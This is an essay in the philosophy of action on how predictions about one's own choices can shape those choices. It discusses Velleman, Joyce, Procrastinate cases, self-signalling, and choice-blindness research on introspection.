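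As evidence, Velleman cites experiments in which people come to want what the experimenters induced them to choose, or show emotions that the experimenters led them to believe they feel. He says this process goes unnoticed in ordinary life because it brings people's characters and self-images into agreement. Psychologists could expose it only by giving people false beliefs about themselves. So the drive that Velleman thinks makes us agents also lets a forecast create a want. The experiments support the claim about forecasts better than they support his theory of agency, since people who adjust their wants to their behaviour may only wish to look consistent.

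Compliance is different because Velleman says that an act must make sense to the agent and that she must also have some motive for it. If Mara has no wish to stay, the forecast leaves her wish for self-understanding with no motive to reinforce. She may still decline just to end the argument with the program, because she is tired of it. That also makes sense and so counts as an action, but she is then acting the part of someone who has given up.

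A reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought that the actor comparison "rings false throughout", but that Velleman's position could probably do without it. A more serious difficulty is that people can deliberately act out of character, as when a cautious man jumps into a fountain on a whim. Velleman could say that the whim makes the jump intelligible, but then almost any action would be intelligible. A habitual liar may also find another lie easier to understand than sudden honesty, so making sense to oneself seems a poor guide to what one should do.

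### Joyce on belief before evidence

You should normally have evidence for something before you believe it. If Mara decides to accept the job, and her decision is a belief that she will, she seems to break this rule, because her record suggests that she will decline. Velleman answers, as Holton explains in *Free Will XV*, that we can correctly affirm either of two incompatible statements if affirming it would make it true. A diner who says "I'll have the salad" is right, and would have been just as right to say "I'll have the soup".

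Velleman calls this *epistemic freedom*. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (2016) compares several accounts of it, using the example of Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading. On each account, both options seem open to her because her beliefs while she deliberates do not compel either decision.

Joyce brings the same idea into decision theory by claiming that a deliberating agent's beliefs about her own decisions make themselves true. He follows Velleman and Anscombe, who held that we know what we are intentionally doing without having to observe ourselves. Because these beliefs make themselves true, he argues, an agent can hold them before she has evidence without paradox.

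Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose Mara's record gives her a 30 per cent chance of accepting, but she nearly always does what she is convinced she will do:

$$P(\text{accepts} \mid \text{convinced she will accept}) = P(\text{declines} \mid \text{convinced she will decline}) = 0.98$$

If she becomes convinced that she will accept, her conviction is new evidence that outweighs her record. She can now be 98 per cent confident that she will accept, although the chance was 30 per cent a moment ago. A conviction that she will decline would support itself in the same way. Both convictions are therefore fixed points, like the two extreme forecasts for a fully conforming agent. Her evidence does not settle which one to adopt, so she has to choose by considering the reasons for going and staying.

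The argument depends on the probability being as high as 0.98. If only three in ten smokers who are convinced they will get through the week without a cigarette do so, a smoker's conviction does not make it reasonable for him to be confident. Velleman explains some weakness of will by our habit of forming beliefs about ourselves slightly before they are true and relying on them to become true. We can fail to notice when they no longer do.

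Some critics still object that Mara cannot have based her belief on this evidence, because she has to form the belief to get the evidence, even if it arrives at the same moment. This seems right. Joyce's argument can show that the belief is well supported once she has it, but it does not explain what entitled her to form it.

### Grice's objection

Paul Grice raised this problem in a 1971 lecture, *Intention and Uncertainty*. If someone has no evidence that he will do something but believes he will because he wants to, this seems to be wishful thinking. It is irrational for someone to believe he will win the lottery because he would like to, so we need to explain why it is any more rational for him to believe he will go for a walk because he would like to.

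The obvious answer is that the walker's belief makes itself true, but Rae Langton doubts that this is enough. In an example that Holton reports, a box contains a square of card that has whatever colour you believe it has. You know that you would be right if you believed it was red, but the same is true of blue, and it is hard to see how you could come to believe either. Langton also questions whether you should form such a belief even if you can, because beliefs are supposed to fit the world, and here the world would fit your belief.

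She also discusses William James's climber, who can save himself only by leaping across a chasm. If he is confident he can make it, his confidence steadies him and he gets across. If he doubts it, he hesitates, misses his footing and falls. He is right in both cases, and he has no evidence in advance that favours confidence, only a strong desire to live.

Velleman accepts part of the charge. He thinks that we regularly engage in wishful thinking about ourselves and that it often works, as when we steel our nerves by believing that we are brave.

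Marušić and Schwenkler deny that deciding requires a leap of faith. Someone who forecasts that a politician will enter an election needs evidence, because the politician's decision does not depend on the forecaster's reasoning. Whether you run a marathon does depend on your reasoning, so they think you can conclude that you will run even if you lack adequate evidence for it. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi similarly suggests that we are entitled by default to rely on our own agency, so we can go straight from our reasons for an act to a view of the future in which we do it, until something shows that we are wrong.

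In both replies, your reasons for acting entitle you to the belief, and this seems to answer Grice where the act is up to you. It does not help with the card, because you have no reasons to weigh for its being red. It helps James's climber only in part. He can decide to leap, and so believe that he will, but he still needs evidence about whether he will land safely, which is not entirely up to him.

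If the reasons do this, though, an intention may not have to be a belief at all. Grice thought that someone who intends to walk *wills* to walk and infers from this that she will. Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, defends a view in which intending to walk involves believing that you will, but this belief is neither the intention itself nor something you infer. Michael Bratman drops the belief requirement altogether. He argues that you can intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home even if you are so absent-minded that you doubt you will remember. Holton suggests that this may be a partial intention that goes with a partial belief. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, analyses an intention as a desire paired with a belief, so the desire remains a distinct part of the intention.

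### "I will not get up"

A man in despair wakes up and thinks, "I will not get up today." Because he believes this, he doesn't try, and he is still in bed that evening. His neighbour, a nurse who has just worked three night shifts, has the same thought and also spends the day in bed. Both beliefs made themselves true, but she seems to have made a decision, while his belief seems to be a symptom of his despair.

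Holton considers a similar case, an insomniac who believes he will not fall asleep and knows that this belief keeps him awake. We would not say he intends to stay awake, but we might if he held the belief because he *wanted* to stay awake. This is why Velleman's definition mentions desire. The nurse expects to stay in bed because she wants to, whereas the man would much rather be up.

The definition has to require that the want produces the belief, not just that the person has both. On a cold morning the man may like the idea of staying in bed, but if his belief that he will stay there comes from despair, he still has not decided anything. The want must also be for what the belief predicts. If he expects to fail because he wants to protect himself from disappointment, a want produces his belief, but it is not a want to fail.

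We can also ask Anscombe's question "Why?" to find out what each belief rests on. The nurse mentions her three night shifts, while the man says he hasn't managed to get up since Sunday. New information should affect them differently. If you tell the nurse that she usually gets up by noon after a night shift, she has no reason to change her plan, but she may change it if you tell her that her daughter is coming to lunch. If you remind the man that he got up on eight of the last ten mornings like this one, his belief should weaken, and he may even get up.

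In practice, despair can also supply reasons. The man may stay in bed because he thinks nothing today is worth getting up for. He has then made a decision, but it may also be a symptom, since his illness may have changed what seems worthwhile to him. He may or may not endorse the decision when he is well.

Mara's belief can change from a symptom-like forecast into an intention without a change in what she believes. Under steering, she reads the forecast on Monday and believes she will decline because the program is usually right. By Friday she wants to stay, and believes she will decline because she wants to. Sometime that week, her belief became an intention by Velleman's definition. She could have said "I'm going to turn it down" every day without noticing the change.

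### Movement as a fulfilled prediction

Some neuroscientists think that predictions also produce bodily movement. In *predictive processing* theories, the brain predicts the signals it will receive from the senses and reduces errors by revising a prediction or by changing the signals to match it. Karl Friston and his colleagues developed the idea, which they call *active inference*, that movement reduces errors by changing the signals.

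To raise your arm, your brain predicts the signals it would receive from your muscles and joints if the arm were already going up. Since the arm is still down, the actual signals don't match the prediction. Reflexes in the spinal cord then contract the muscles until the signals match. The brain could instead correct the error by dropping the prediction, but then your arm would stay where it was. To prevent this, the brain temporarily gives less weight to the signals from the resting arm.

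This resembles Velleman's theory, since a prediction that is false at first makes itself true. Reducing the weight of the present signals is also a little like setting aside evidence about what one is likely to do, which Joyce permits. But these predictions are about sensations in muscles, and people are not aware of making them, whereas Velleman's are about acts such as turning down a job and depend on a person's wish to understand herself. Friston could therefore be right about how arms move even if Velleman is wrong about intentions.

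In more ambitious versions, predictions also take the place of desires. A hungry animal has a deep-seated expectation of being fed, and it looks for food to make that expectation come true. Critics object that a creature concerned only with avoiding surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston replies that animals expect food and warmth, so a dark room would soon surprise them. The philosopher Colin Klein thinks the problem remains. He argues that the solutions available to predictive-coding theories either fail to fit the evidence or require calculations that no brain could carry out.

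The reply also stretches the meaning of "expect". A starving man may be certain that he will not eat tomorrow and still spend the day looking for food. A defender of the theory has to say that the man makes two predictions, one that follows the evidence and another that persists despite it and drives his search. But a state that moves him to look for food, even when he is sure he will find none, functions as a desire.

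Mara can ask whether she wants what she expects only if the theory allows predictions that make themselves true as well as predictions that follow the evidence. She can then ask whether she would still think "I will stay" after learning that people like her usually go.

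## Giving in to a prediction of oneself

White gives the example of a friend who has just come into a large sum of money. You ask what he will do with it, and he says he will probably lose it all at the races. You suggest that he save it, or spend it on the repairs his house needs. He agrees that this would be better but says you have misunderstood him. He was predicting what he will do, and anyone who knows him would predict the same. White thinks the friend is failing to take responsibility for himself, because he speculates about something he could decide.

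The friend's prediction may be sound. If he had then asked you to keep the money until he had hired a roofer, the same prediction would have helped him do what he thinks best. In Hieronymi's examples of marrying and adopting, the prediction agrees with what the agent wants herself to do, but the friend's prediction conflicts with what he wants on reflection, and he has to deal with that conflict somehow.

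### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers usually discuss such conflicts through Professor Procrastinate, a character from a 1978 essay by Holly Smith whom Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took up in 1986. *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate* (Chung, 2019) restates a version in which he is invited to review a book. He is the best person to review it, and the best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. Only his own choices stand in the way of his writing it. But if he accepts, he will keep putting the work off, and the book will get no review. If he declines, someone less suitable can review it.

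According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), actualists think he ought to decline, because the outcome would be better if he declined than if he accepted. Possibilists think he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action he could carry out.

Both answers have an awkward consequence. If Procrastinate does what possibilists say he should do today, the book will go unreviewed. Under actualism, he seems to benefit from being unreliable, since he may turn the review down while a conscientious colleague would have to accept it. Timmerman and Cohen object that actualism lets agents avoid incurring moral obligations.

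Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, think Procrastinate should turn the review down, but also that he should accept it and get it written. He can't do both, so this looks like a contradiction. They reply, in a passage that *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, that he ought to say no only because he wouldn't write if he said yes. If he did say yes and write, that would no longer be true, so he would have no obligation to say no and would have done everything he ought to do.

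A middle position depends on what Cohen and Timmerman, in *Probabilism*, call a *securable* set of acts. An agent can secure a set of acts now if some intention she could form now would lead her to perform all of them. If every intention Procrastinate could form today would wear off before he started writing, he cannot secure the review by accepting, and on this view he has no obligation to accept and write. This seems the most useful of these answers for someone who is deciding, because it directs his attention to what he can settle today.

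These positions mostly concern what he ought to do given all the facts, whether or not he knows them. Procrastinate has only a forecast of what he will do, and it may be uncertain. One approach, which White attributes to Jackson, is to choose the act with the highest expected value, treating one's own later choices as uncertain outcomes. If, for example, a review by Procrastinate is worth 10, one by someone else 4 and none 0, he should accept only if he thinks he is more than 40 per cent likely to write it. A low chance can be enough when more is at stake. White imagines a man named Green, who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. If he goes in, he will probably leave without confessing, but confessing may matter so much that he should still go in.

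Counting one's own failings in this way can sound like an excuse. White quotes David Enoch's example of someone who hears that he ought to save a drowning child and replies that he isn't going to. That reply fails because he can decide now to save the child. White accepts that what you have reason to do never depends on what you are willing to do at that moment. But he thinks it can depend on what you will be willing to do later, because you may have no way of settling that now. Procrastinate cannot do next month's writing this morning, but your friend could ring a roofer today.

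### Prevent, plan around, resist or concede

*Prediction and Decision* distinguishes several ways of responding to a forecast that one will decide badly. Procrastinate could *prevent* the predicted failure by betting a colleague a large sum that he will finish the review. He could *plan around* it by declining the review so that someone else can write it. He could *resist* it by accepting and resolving to write despite the forecast. Or he could *concede* to it by making the failure part of his plan, for instance by accepting in order to get a free copy of the book.

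Preventing the predicted behaviour is usually best, since it secures the outcome the person thinks best. Hieronymi gives the example of a parent who thinks she should let her child cry but knows she will give in, so she leaves the child with her partner and goes out. Even this involves a minor defect of agency, because the parent can't count on herself to decide well later and so manages her own decision much as she would someone else's.

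Resistance suits some cases better than others. An oracle tells Oedipus that he will kill his father, and he can do little except try not to. His resolve never wavers, and the Fates have to deceive him to make the prophecy come true. The forecast for Procrastinate, however, is that his resolve will fail, so resolving harder is unlikely to help much. "Resistance can be recommended only to the strong," Hieronymi writes. She also thinks it matters who bears the risk, and in Procrastinate's case much of it falls on other people.

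Sometimes a person has made no plan by the time temptation arrives. If she then does what she predicted, she has still decided, and decided badly. Hieronymi regards this as ordinary weakness of will and thinks its predictability makes it no more puzzling.

### The two Pierres

Conceding is the hardest response to judge. White's main example is Pierre, whose friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal this one eventually. Telling it today would impress some popular people, so he decides he may as well betray his friend now.

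Pierre has correctly worked out that a betrayal with some benefit is better than a betrayal with none, but he still seems to be making an excuse. His selfishness doesn't fully explain why, since White thinks it would be just as wrong for him to tell the secret to cheer up someone who needs it. White also describes a dieter who expects to give up his diet soon and so sees no point in refusing a pizza today. The dieter affects only his own interests, yet his reasoning seems wrong in the same way.

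Someone might want to ring her mother on Mother's Day but send an email instead because she expects to say something cruel on the phone. She also settles for second best because of a prediction about herself, but her choice seems reasonable. White explains the difference by asking whether the reason for preferring the second-best act to the worst is also a reason for preferring it to the best.

| | Best | Second best | Worst | Reason for the second best | Does it also count against the best? |
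|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's Day | Ring and be kind | Send an email | Ring and be cruel | Sparing her feelings | No |
| Pierre | Keep the secret | Tell it now and impress people | Tell it later for nothing | Impressing people | Yes |
| The dieter | Keep to the diet | Eat the pizza, then give up | Refuse the pizza, then give up | Enjoying the pizza | Yes |

If it does, White says, it cannot help justify the second-best act. Pierre's wish to impress people was always a reason to tell the secret, and his friend's trust outweighed it. Expecting to fail his friend does not entitle him to count that reason again. White calls this an *anti-opportunism constraint* because it stops people from benefiting from their own expected faults.

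In a footnote, White describes another version of Pierre, who expects that if he doesn't tell the secret now, he will blurt it out later, when it would do his friend's reputation far more harm. Protecting that reputation is not a reason against keeping the secret, so it could justify telling now. This Pierre also plans a betrayal, but he does so to limit the damage.

The constraint can also separate good and bad reasons for the same act. Suppose that Mara, on reflection, wants the Lisbon job but expects to lose her nerve when she rings to accept. If she declines by email tonight to spare herself the anxiety, she is acting on a reason that she thinks should not decide the matter. But her reason passes White's test if she declines tonight because the company's second choice needs an answer by morning and she is sure she would decline tomorrow anyway. She should probably try ringing with a friend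 beside her before she declines for either reason.

Hieronymi agrees with White about both Pierres but explains the fault slightly differently. White objects to Pierre's attitude towards his own character, since he treats his disloyalty as a stroke of luck, whereas Hieronymi objects to his reasons. He thinks betraying his friend later would be a poor decision, yet he betrays him now for the same kind of reason that would make the later decision poor. Hieronymi also suspects that the second Pierre seems more acceptable partly because he appears to have planned ahead, while the first appears to be rationalising a temptation he feels at the time.

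Neither diagnosis covers another of White's cases. Patty is giving up smoking but keeps an almost full packet, because she will probably start again and would then save about 10 dollars. Thrift is not a reason to smoke, so her reasoning passes White's test, and it seems to pass Hieronymi's too. White considers a further rule that would discount such savings when forgoing them makes success more likely, but he is unsure whether we need one. Expected value may be enough to explain the mistake in her reasoning. Suppose Patty has an 80 per cent chance of relapsing if she keeps the packet and a 79 per cent chance if she throws it away. Throwing it away is then the better choice if she values giving up at more than about 800 dollars. Keeping the packet also helps to make her prediction come true, because she will have cigarettes at hand when she next craves one.

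### Weakness and difficulty

Berislav Marušić thinks there is something evasive about predicting one's own choices. In a passage White quotes, he defines *epistemic evasion* as using evidence to settle whether you will do something when it is up to you whether you do it. On Marušić's view, Procrastinate should treat his record of delay as a sign of difficulty, just as the runner in Marušić and Schwenkler's marathon example treats the chance of not running. If he still thinks the review is worth the struggle, he should accept and keep two weeks free to write it.

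White replies that a person can predict her own choice without denying responsibility for it. A woman who expects to be cruel to her mother on the phone believes that if she resolves now to be kind, she may not keep to it during the call. She can still accept that she would be choosing her words and would be to blame for them.

Hieronymi objects that difficulty is often not the problem. Writing the review might be the least troublesome way for Procrastinate to get the outcome he wants, if he could count on himself to do it. This seems right, since many of the tasks people put off for months, such as answering a letter, take twenty minutes and little effort. It would be inaccurate to tell someone that such a letter will be hard to answer, but telling him that he probably won't answer it may lead him to ask someone else to.

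Marušić's advice is still useful, because someone who only predicts failure may never look for a plan that would prevent it. The views differ when the agent has made his plan and the evidence still suggests he will probably fail. Marušić and Schwenkler think that we must then sometimes be resolute, even though no bookmaker would share our confidence. This is good advice for a runner who risks little more than some time and a registration fee, but worse advice for Procrastinate, because if he fails, the book's author will go without a review.

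### Bad faith

People often call giving in to a prediction of oneself *bad faith*, a term from Jean-Paul Sartre. Hieronymi thinks Sartre used it for two opposite mistakes.

One way to give in to a prediction of oneself is to treat it as if it settled the matter. A man tells himself that he is going to gamble the money away and so has nothing to decide. But he will gamble only if he decides to, and at some level he knows this, so he has to deceive himself to keep up the pretence. White's friend at least comes close to this.

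The other is to treat a decision as if it were a forecast. An astronomer who has predicted an eclipse doesn't have to do anything more for it to happen. Sartre's gambler wants his decision to stop gambling to settle his future in the same way. But the decision lasts only as long as he keeps to it, and he has to do that again whenever he passes a casino.

On this reading, many people who give in to a forecast are not in bad faith. Pierre knows that he is choosing to betray his friend, and what he does is wrong for other reasons. The same person can also give in with or without bad faith. Mara is in bad faith if she says that the program has settled the question, but not if she says that she could accept the job but is too tired to go against the program. In that case she is being honest about her part in the decision, even though she doesn't stand by it.

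### Acting for the sake of the news

The dieter's argument is tempting partly because one pizza makes almost no difference to his health. The same is true of every later pizza, so it is hard to say what he gains by refusing any one of them. Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, suggest that he gains, in part, good news about himself. They call an act *self-signalling* if someone does it to get good news about her own character or prospects, even if the act doesn't change them.

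Their main evidence is an experiment by Quattrone and Tversky (1984), who asked people to keep a hand in cold water for as long as they could bear it. The researchers then told them that the way exercise changed a person's tolerance of cold could reveal a life-shortening heart condition. Half heard that a bad heart would increase tolerance, and half that it would reduce it. They all repeated the test after about a minute of vigorous exercise, and the vast majority changed in the direction that suggested a healthy heart. Most were not aware of trying to influence the result. Bodner also found that people who thought themselves insufficiently altruistic pledged relatively more to charity when they were unlikely to have to pay.

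In Prelec and Bodner's model, a person has some disposition $\theta$, such as how generous she is, that influences her choices but that she cannot discover by introspection. The value to her of an act $x$ is

$$u(x,\theta) + \lambda \sum_{\theta'} V(\theta')\,\big[f(\theta' \mid x) - f(\theta')\big]$$

The first term, $u(x,\theta)$, is the ordinary value of the act and its results to someone with her disposition. The sum runs over all the dispositions $\theta'$ she might have. $V(\theta')$ is how much she would like to learn that she has disposition $\theta'$, $f(\theta')$ is the probability she gives it before acting, and $f(\theta' \mid x)$ is the probability she gives it afterwards. The weight $\lambda$ measures how much news about her disposition affects her choices. If $\lambda$ is zero, only the ordinary value counts.

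Suppose Nadia is deciding whether to give 50 euros to a charity. (The numbers are illustrative.) She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she is generous. Learning for certain that she is generous would be worth 10 to her, learning that she isn't would be worth 0, and $\lambda$ is 1. She believes that a generous person would give 80 per cent of the time and an ungenerous one 20 per cent of the time. Giving would therefore raise her probability of being generous from 0.5 to 0.8, and keeping the money would lower it to 0.2. The ordinary value of giving is −2, because she would miss the money slightly more than she would enjoy helping.

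| | Ordinary value | Value of the news | Total | Total if she already knows she is generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give | −2 | 10 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Keep the money | 0 | 10 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −3 | −3 | 0 |

She gives, although she would have kept the money if she had cared only about its ordinary value. Now suppose that before she decides, a program she trusts completely forecasts that she will be generous all her life, whatever she does today. She is then certain that she is generous, so the news from either act has no value, and she keeps the money. A forecast that she will never be generous would have the same effect. Near certainty can also be enough to stop her giving. If the forecast raised her probability of being generous to 0.9, the news from giving would still be worth 2.8 more than the news from keeping, which outweighs the cost of 2. At 0.95 the difference falls to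 1.6, and she keeps the money.

Some philosophers have doubted that self-signalling makes sense, since giving in order to feel generous seems to be poor evidence of generosity. Prelec and Bodner consider two kinds of people. The first takes her acts at face value, as Nadia does, and ends up thinking too well of herself, which Prelec and Bodner think may be close to how people really are. The second allows for her own motive. If Nadia realised that she would give whether or not she was generous, she would learn nothing from giving, and her total for it would be −2. If she also thought that only an ungenerous person would refuse, keeping the money would lower her probability of being generous to 0, for a total of −5. She would still give, but to avoid bad news about herself. Prelec and Bodner compare this to compulsive hand-washing, in which washing never proves that one's hands are clean but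 failing to wash proves that they are dirty.

The forecast has to hold whatever she does today. If the program had predicted only that she would give the 50 euros, she would prove it wrong by keeping them. She might then doubt what it implied about her character, and she could learn something from her choice again. Prelec (2011), in *Decision Analysis from a Neo-Calvinist Point of View*, quotes an example by Monterosso and Ainslie of a forecast that holds either way. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a packet a day from tomorrow, whether or not she smokes now, so refusing the cigarette seems pointless. If the angel says instead that she will never smoke after today, the cigarette seems harmless. She has a reason to refuse it only while her future is in doubt. Prelec explains the strictness of early Calvinists in a similar way. They believed that God had already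 chosen whom to save and that good works could not change this, but they could still treat them as a sign that he had chosen them.

This helps to explain why a forecast of failure makes it easier to give in. The dieter who is sure he will fail learns nothing worse about himself by eating the pizza. But his forecast is only an inference from his past diets, and refusing the pizza today would be some evidence against it. If he treats the forecast as certain and eats the pizza, he misses the chance to get that evidence and will have one more failure to predict from tomorrow.

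The forecast that would remove the motive also depends on what news the person wants. Prelec and Bodner describe two men, Tom and Harry, who are both tempted by a casual affair. Tom doesn't want to be the kind of man who enjoys such affairs, while Harry cares only about how many he is likely to have. Harry would learn all he wants to know from a reliable forecast that he will have very few. From the same forecast, Tom still wouldn't know whether he has little desire for affairs or keeps resisting a strong desire.

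## What introspection shows about where a decision came from

Tom could ask himself whether he has little desire for affairs. In Prelec and Bodner's model this would not help, because he can learn about his dispositions only from what he does. Psychologists have tested how much people can report about their own choices, usually smaller ones than Tom's, such as which of two faces is more attractive or which home to rent. Some results suggest that people have little insight into their own minds, and others that they have a lot. Much of this conflict disappears once we separate three things a person could be reporting.

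### The choice, the weights and their source

When Mara's friend asks why she turned the job down, Mara might describe her *choice* (which option she took and whether she wanted it), the *weights* (how much each consideration counted), or the *source* of the weights (whatever made those considerations count as much as they did). She would be reporting a weight if she said "I stayed for the choir," and part of its source if she added "I have sung with these people since I was twelve."

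The true answers depend on which history is the real one.

| Question | Tracking | Steering | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did she choose, and did she want it? | Declined, and wanted to stay | Declined, and wanted to stay | Declined, with no settled want |
| What weighed most? | Her sister's children and the choir | Her sister's children and the choir | Going against the program seemed pointless |
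| What gave it that weight? | Her years at home | The forecast | The forecast, and perhaps tiredness |

If Mara can accurately report what she wants and how much each want matters to her, she can rule out compliance. To tell tracking from steering, she also has to know where the decision came from.

### Self-interpretation

According to the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people learn about their own attitudes partly by observing their behaviour and its circumstances, much as an onlooker would. They rely on this most when their feelings are weak or unclear. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds a related view, that we know our own attitudes by using the same ability we use to understand other people. On this view, we have more evidence about ourselves than our friends do, since we can notice our own feelings, mental images and silent speech, but we still have to interpret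 it. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, use a song to illustrate the difference between noticing something in your mind and inferring it. You can hear a song playing in your head, or you can infer that one must be playing there because you have been humming it.

If we can learn our preferences only by interpreting ourselves, then Mara's statement that she wants to stay is a prediction based on her self-image, and the program's forecast may have influenced it. Suppose her stomach sinks when she pictures the airport. She could take this as a sign that she doesn't want to leave home or that she hates flying. Having read "decline", she may find the first reading more natural. Her statement would then not be an independent check on the forecast, because the forecast had helped shape it.

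*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the best-known early defence of a view like this. They argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. Someone can recall her mother's maiden name at once without being able to say how she did it, yet she answers fluently when asked why she took a job. Nisbett and Wilson thought she does so by judging which causes would plausibly lead someone to take a job. Her answer will be right when the real cause is plausible and easy to notice, and wrong otherwise.

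In one of the experiments they reviewed, from 1967, Valins and Ray recruited people who were afraid of snakes. The participants watched slides of snakes mixed with slides showing the word "SHOCK", each followed by an electric shock. Meanwhile they heard what they took to be their own heartbeat, which sped up for the shock slides but never for the snakes. The researchers then asked them to approach a boa constrictor and, if possible, touch it. The participants went closer than people who had heard the same sounds but believed they were irrelevant noise. Yet when asked how frightened they were of snakes, they did not report being less afraid.

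This is a small version of Mara's situation, since people's false reading of themselves changed what they did. But it only partly fits self-perception theory. If the participants had concluded from their heartbeats that snakes didn't scare them, and had based their reports of fear on such conclusions, they should also have reported less fear. Nisbett and Wilson took the gap between behaviour and reports to show that the inference was not conscious. In most of the studies they reviewed, the experiment similarly changed behaviour or bodily responses but made no significant difference to what people said. They also asked the original researchers how closely reports and behaviour correlated across participants. Only three could still supply the figures, and in each case the correlation was close to zero.

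However, finding no difference is weak evidence, because a rough question about fear can easily miss a modest change. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's review was selective, and that participants' ideas about what the experimenter expected could account for much of their data. It also criticises Nisbett and Wilson for treating it as a sign of poor access when participants explained their behaviour the same way outside observers did. Two people can reach the same answer in different ways. For example, a woman with a stone in her shoe can feel why she is limping, while a passer-by gives the same explanation after seeing her shake the stone out.

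The forum post *The limits of introspection* cites Nisbett and Wilson to suggest that we make up our goals and preferences as we go along. Most of their evidence is too narrow to support this. It concerns why people responded as they did, so it bears on what influenced a response and how much each influence mattered. Someone can be wrong about why she likes a film and still be right that she likes it.

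### Explaining a choice one did not make

A later series of experiments seemed to show that people can be wrong even about what they chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked why they had chosen it, but in three of the fifteen pairs he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph.

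People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Even counting every later sign that they had noticed, the figure was no more than 26 per cent. It made no difference whether the two faces were fairly similar or quite different. When people failed to notice, they explained why they had preferred a face they had in fact turned down. Some cited features that only the new face had, such as the dark hair of a woman they had been handed in place of a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked. Johansson and his colleagues named the effect *choice blindness*.

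*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. The method can show that a particular person's explanation is false. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came mostly from differences between groups, so it couldn't show which people were mistaken.

Explanations of swapped choices were about as long, detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real ones, so we cannot recognise a true explanation by how fluent or sincere it sounds. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of this, on which people normally invent their reasons and we would need an argument to believe that they ever report them truthfully. The similarity doesn't establish this, since an honest witness may sound like a practised liar and still be telling the truth.

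Forgetting is not enough to explain choice blindness. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate how likeable 20 faces were, from 1 to 10. They then showed people their ratings and asked them to justify some, three of which they had secretly changed by three points. People spotted about 40 per cent of the changes. The researchers later revealed that they had altered some ratings and asked for the original ones. People gave the altered figure only about 3 per cent of the time, and came within one point of their real rating about 85 per cent of the time. They did not do significantly better where they had spotted the change. Some may have judged the faces afresh instead of remembering their ratings, but either way their opinions had mostly stayed the same.

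Defending a swapped choice can still affect what people like. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) repeated the face experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore, who noticed 17 per cent of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, the participants rated each face separately. For the 25 people who rated the faces twice, the figures below show how much higher they rated the face they had really picked than the one they had rejected, in standard deviations.

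| What people did after choosing | Same day | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no explanation | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained their real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained the swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Explaining the swapped choice cut people's preference for the face they had picked by almost half, so this looks like a mild case of steering. But on average they still preferred that face, and the effect was gone two weeks later.

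People also seem to use their own movements to work out what they chose. In an experiment that reversed the usual trick, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (*The right face at the wrong place*, 2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through the wrong action, and that rejecting it changed their later preferences. This supports Bem and Carruthers, since people who simply knew which face they wanted would have had no reason to reject it.

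### Noticing and not saying so

The usual measure of choice blindness counts a swap as unnoticed unless the person mentions it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested whether people notice more than they say. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and in the second, 23 chose between black-and-white faces. Each person made thirty choices on a computer, eight of them with swaps. Before explaining a choice, participants looked at the picture for five seconds while a camera measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised.

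People mentioned 56 per cent of the swaps in the first experiment and 60 per cent in the second. Their pupils widened at the swaps whether or not they mentioned them. After the first experiment, the researchers showed people all thirty pairs and asked which ones had involved a swap. People correctly picked out 115 of the 138 swaps they hadn't mentioned. Of the ten people who never mentioned a swap, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Many of those who mentioned only some of the swaps had assumed at first that they had pressed the wrong key.

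Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people often detect the swaps and keep quiet. They are probably right about the colour photographs, since 30 of the 41 participants described the switching before anyone told them about it. The evidence from faces is weaker. People later identified only 20 of the 68 face swaps they hadn't mentioned, or 29 per cent, which is still well above the 9 per cent of ordinary trials they wrongly picked out.

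The pupil data are also inconclusive. In the first experiment, only 11 people had usable recordings of swaps that they neither mentioned at the time nor identified later. Their pupils did not widen significantly on these trials, of which there were 16 in total. In the second experiment, pupils did widen on such trials, which could mean that people had noticed the swap and then forgotten it, or that the brain registered something they never became aware of. An earlier team had also found widening at unreported swaps and attributed it to mental effort without awareness, but pupil widening alone can't show which explanation is right.

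The new experiments also don't show that most people in the original study had noticed the swaps and kept quiet. Petter Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews afterwards had confirmed people were not just afraid to say something odd was going on. His participants saw three swaps rather than eight, and a photograph that slides across a table is harder to doubt than one on a screen. Taya's results fall in between. Twelve of the 32 participants mentioned a swap at the time, and another twelve did so when asked whether they had noticed any problems with the task.

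On Grassi's account, eight of the ten people who stayed silent said that they had given reasons for the swapped pictures as if they had chosen them, even though they knew they had not. So whether or not people notice the swaps, they can readily give reasons that played no part in their choice.

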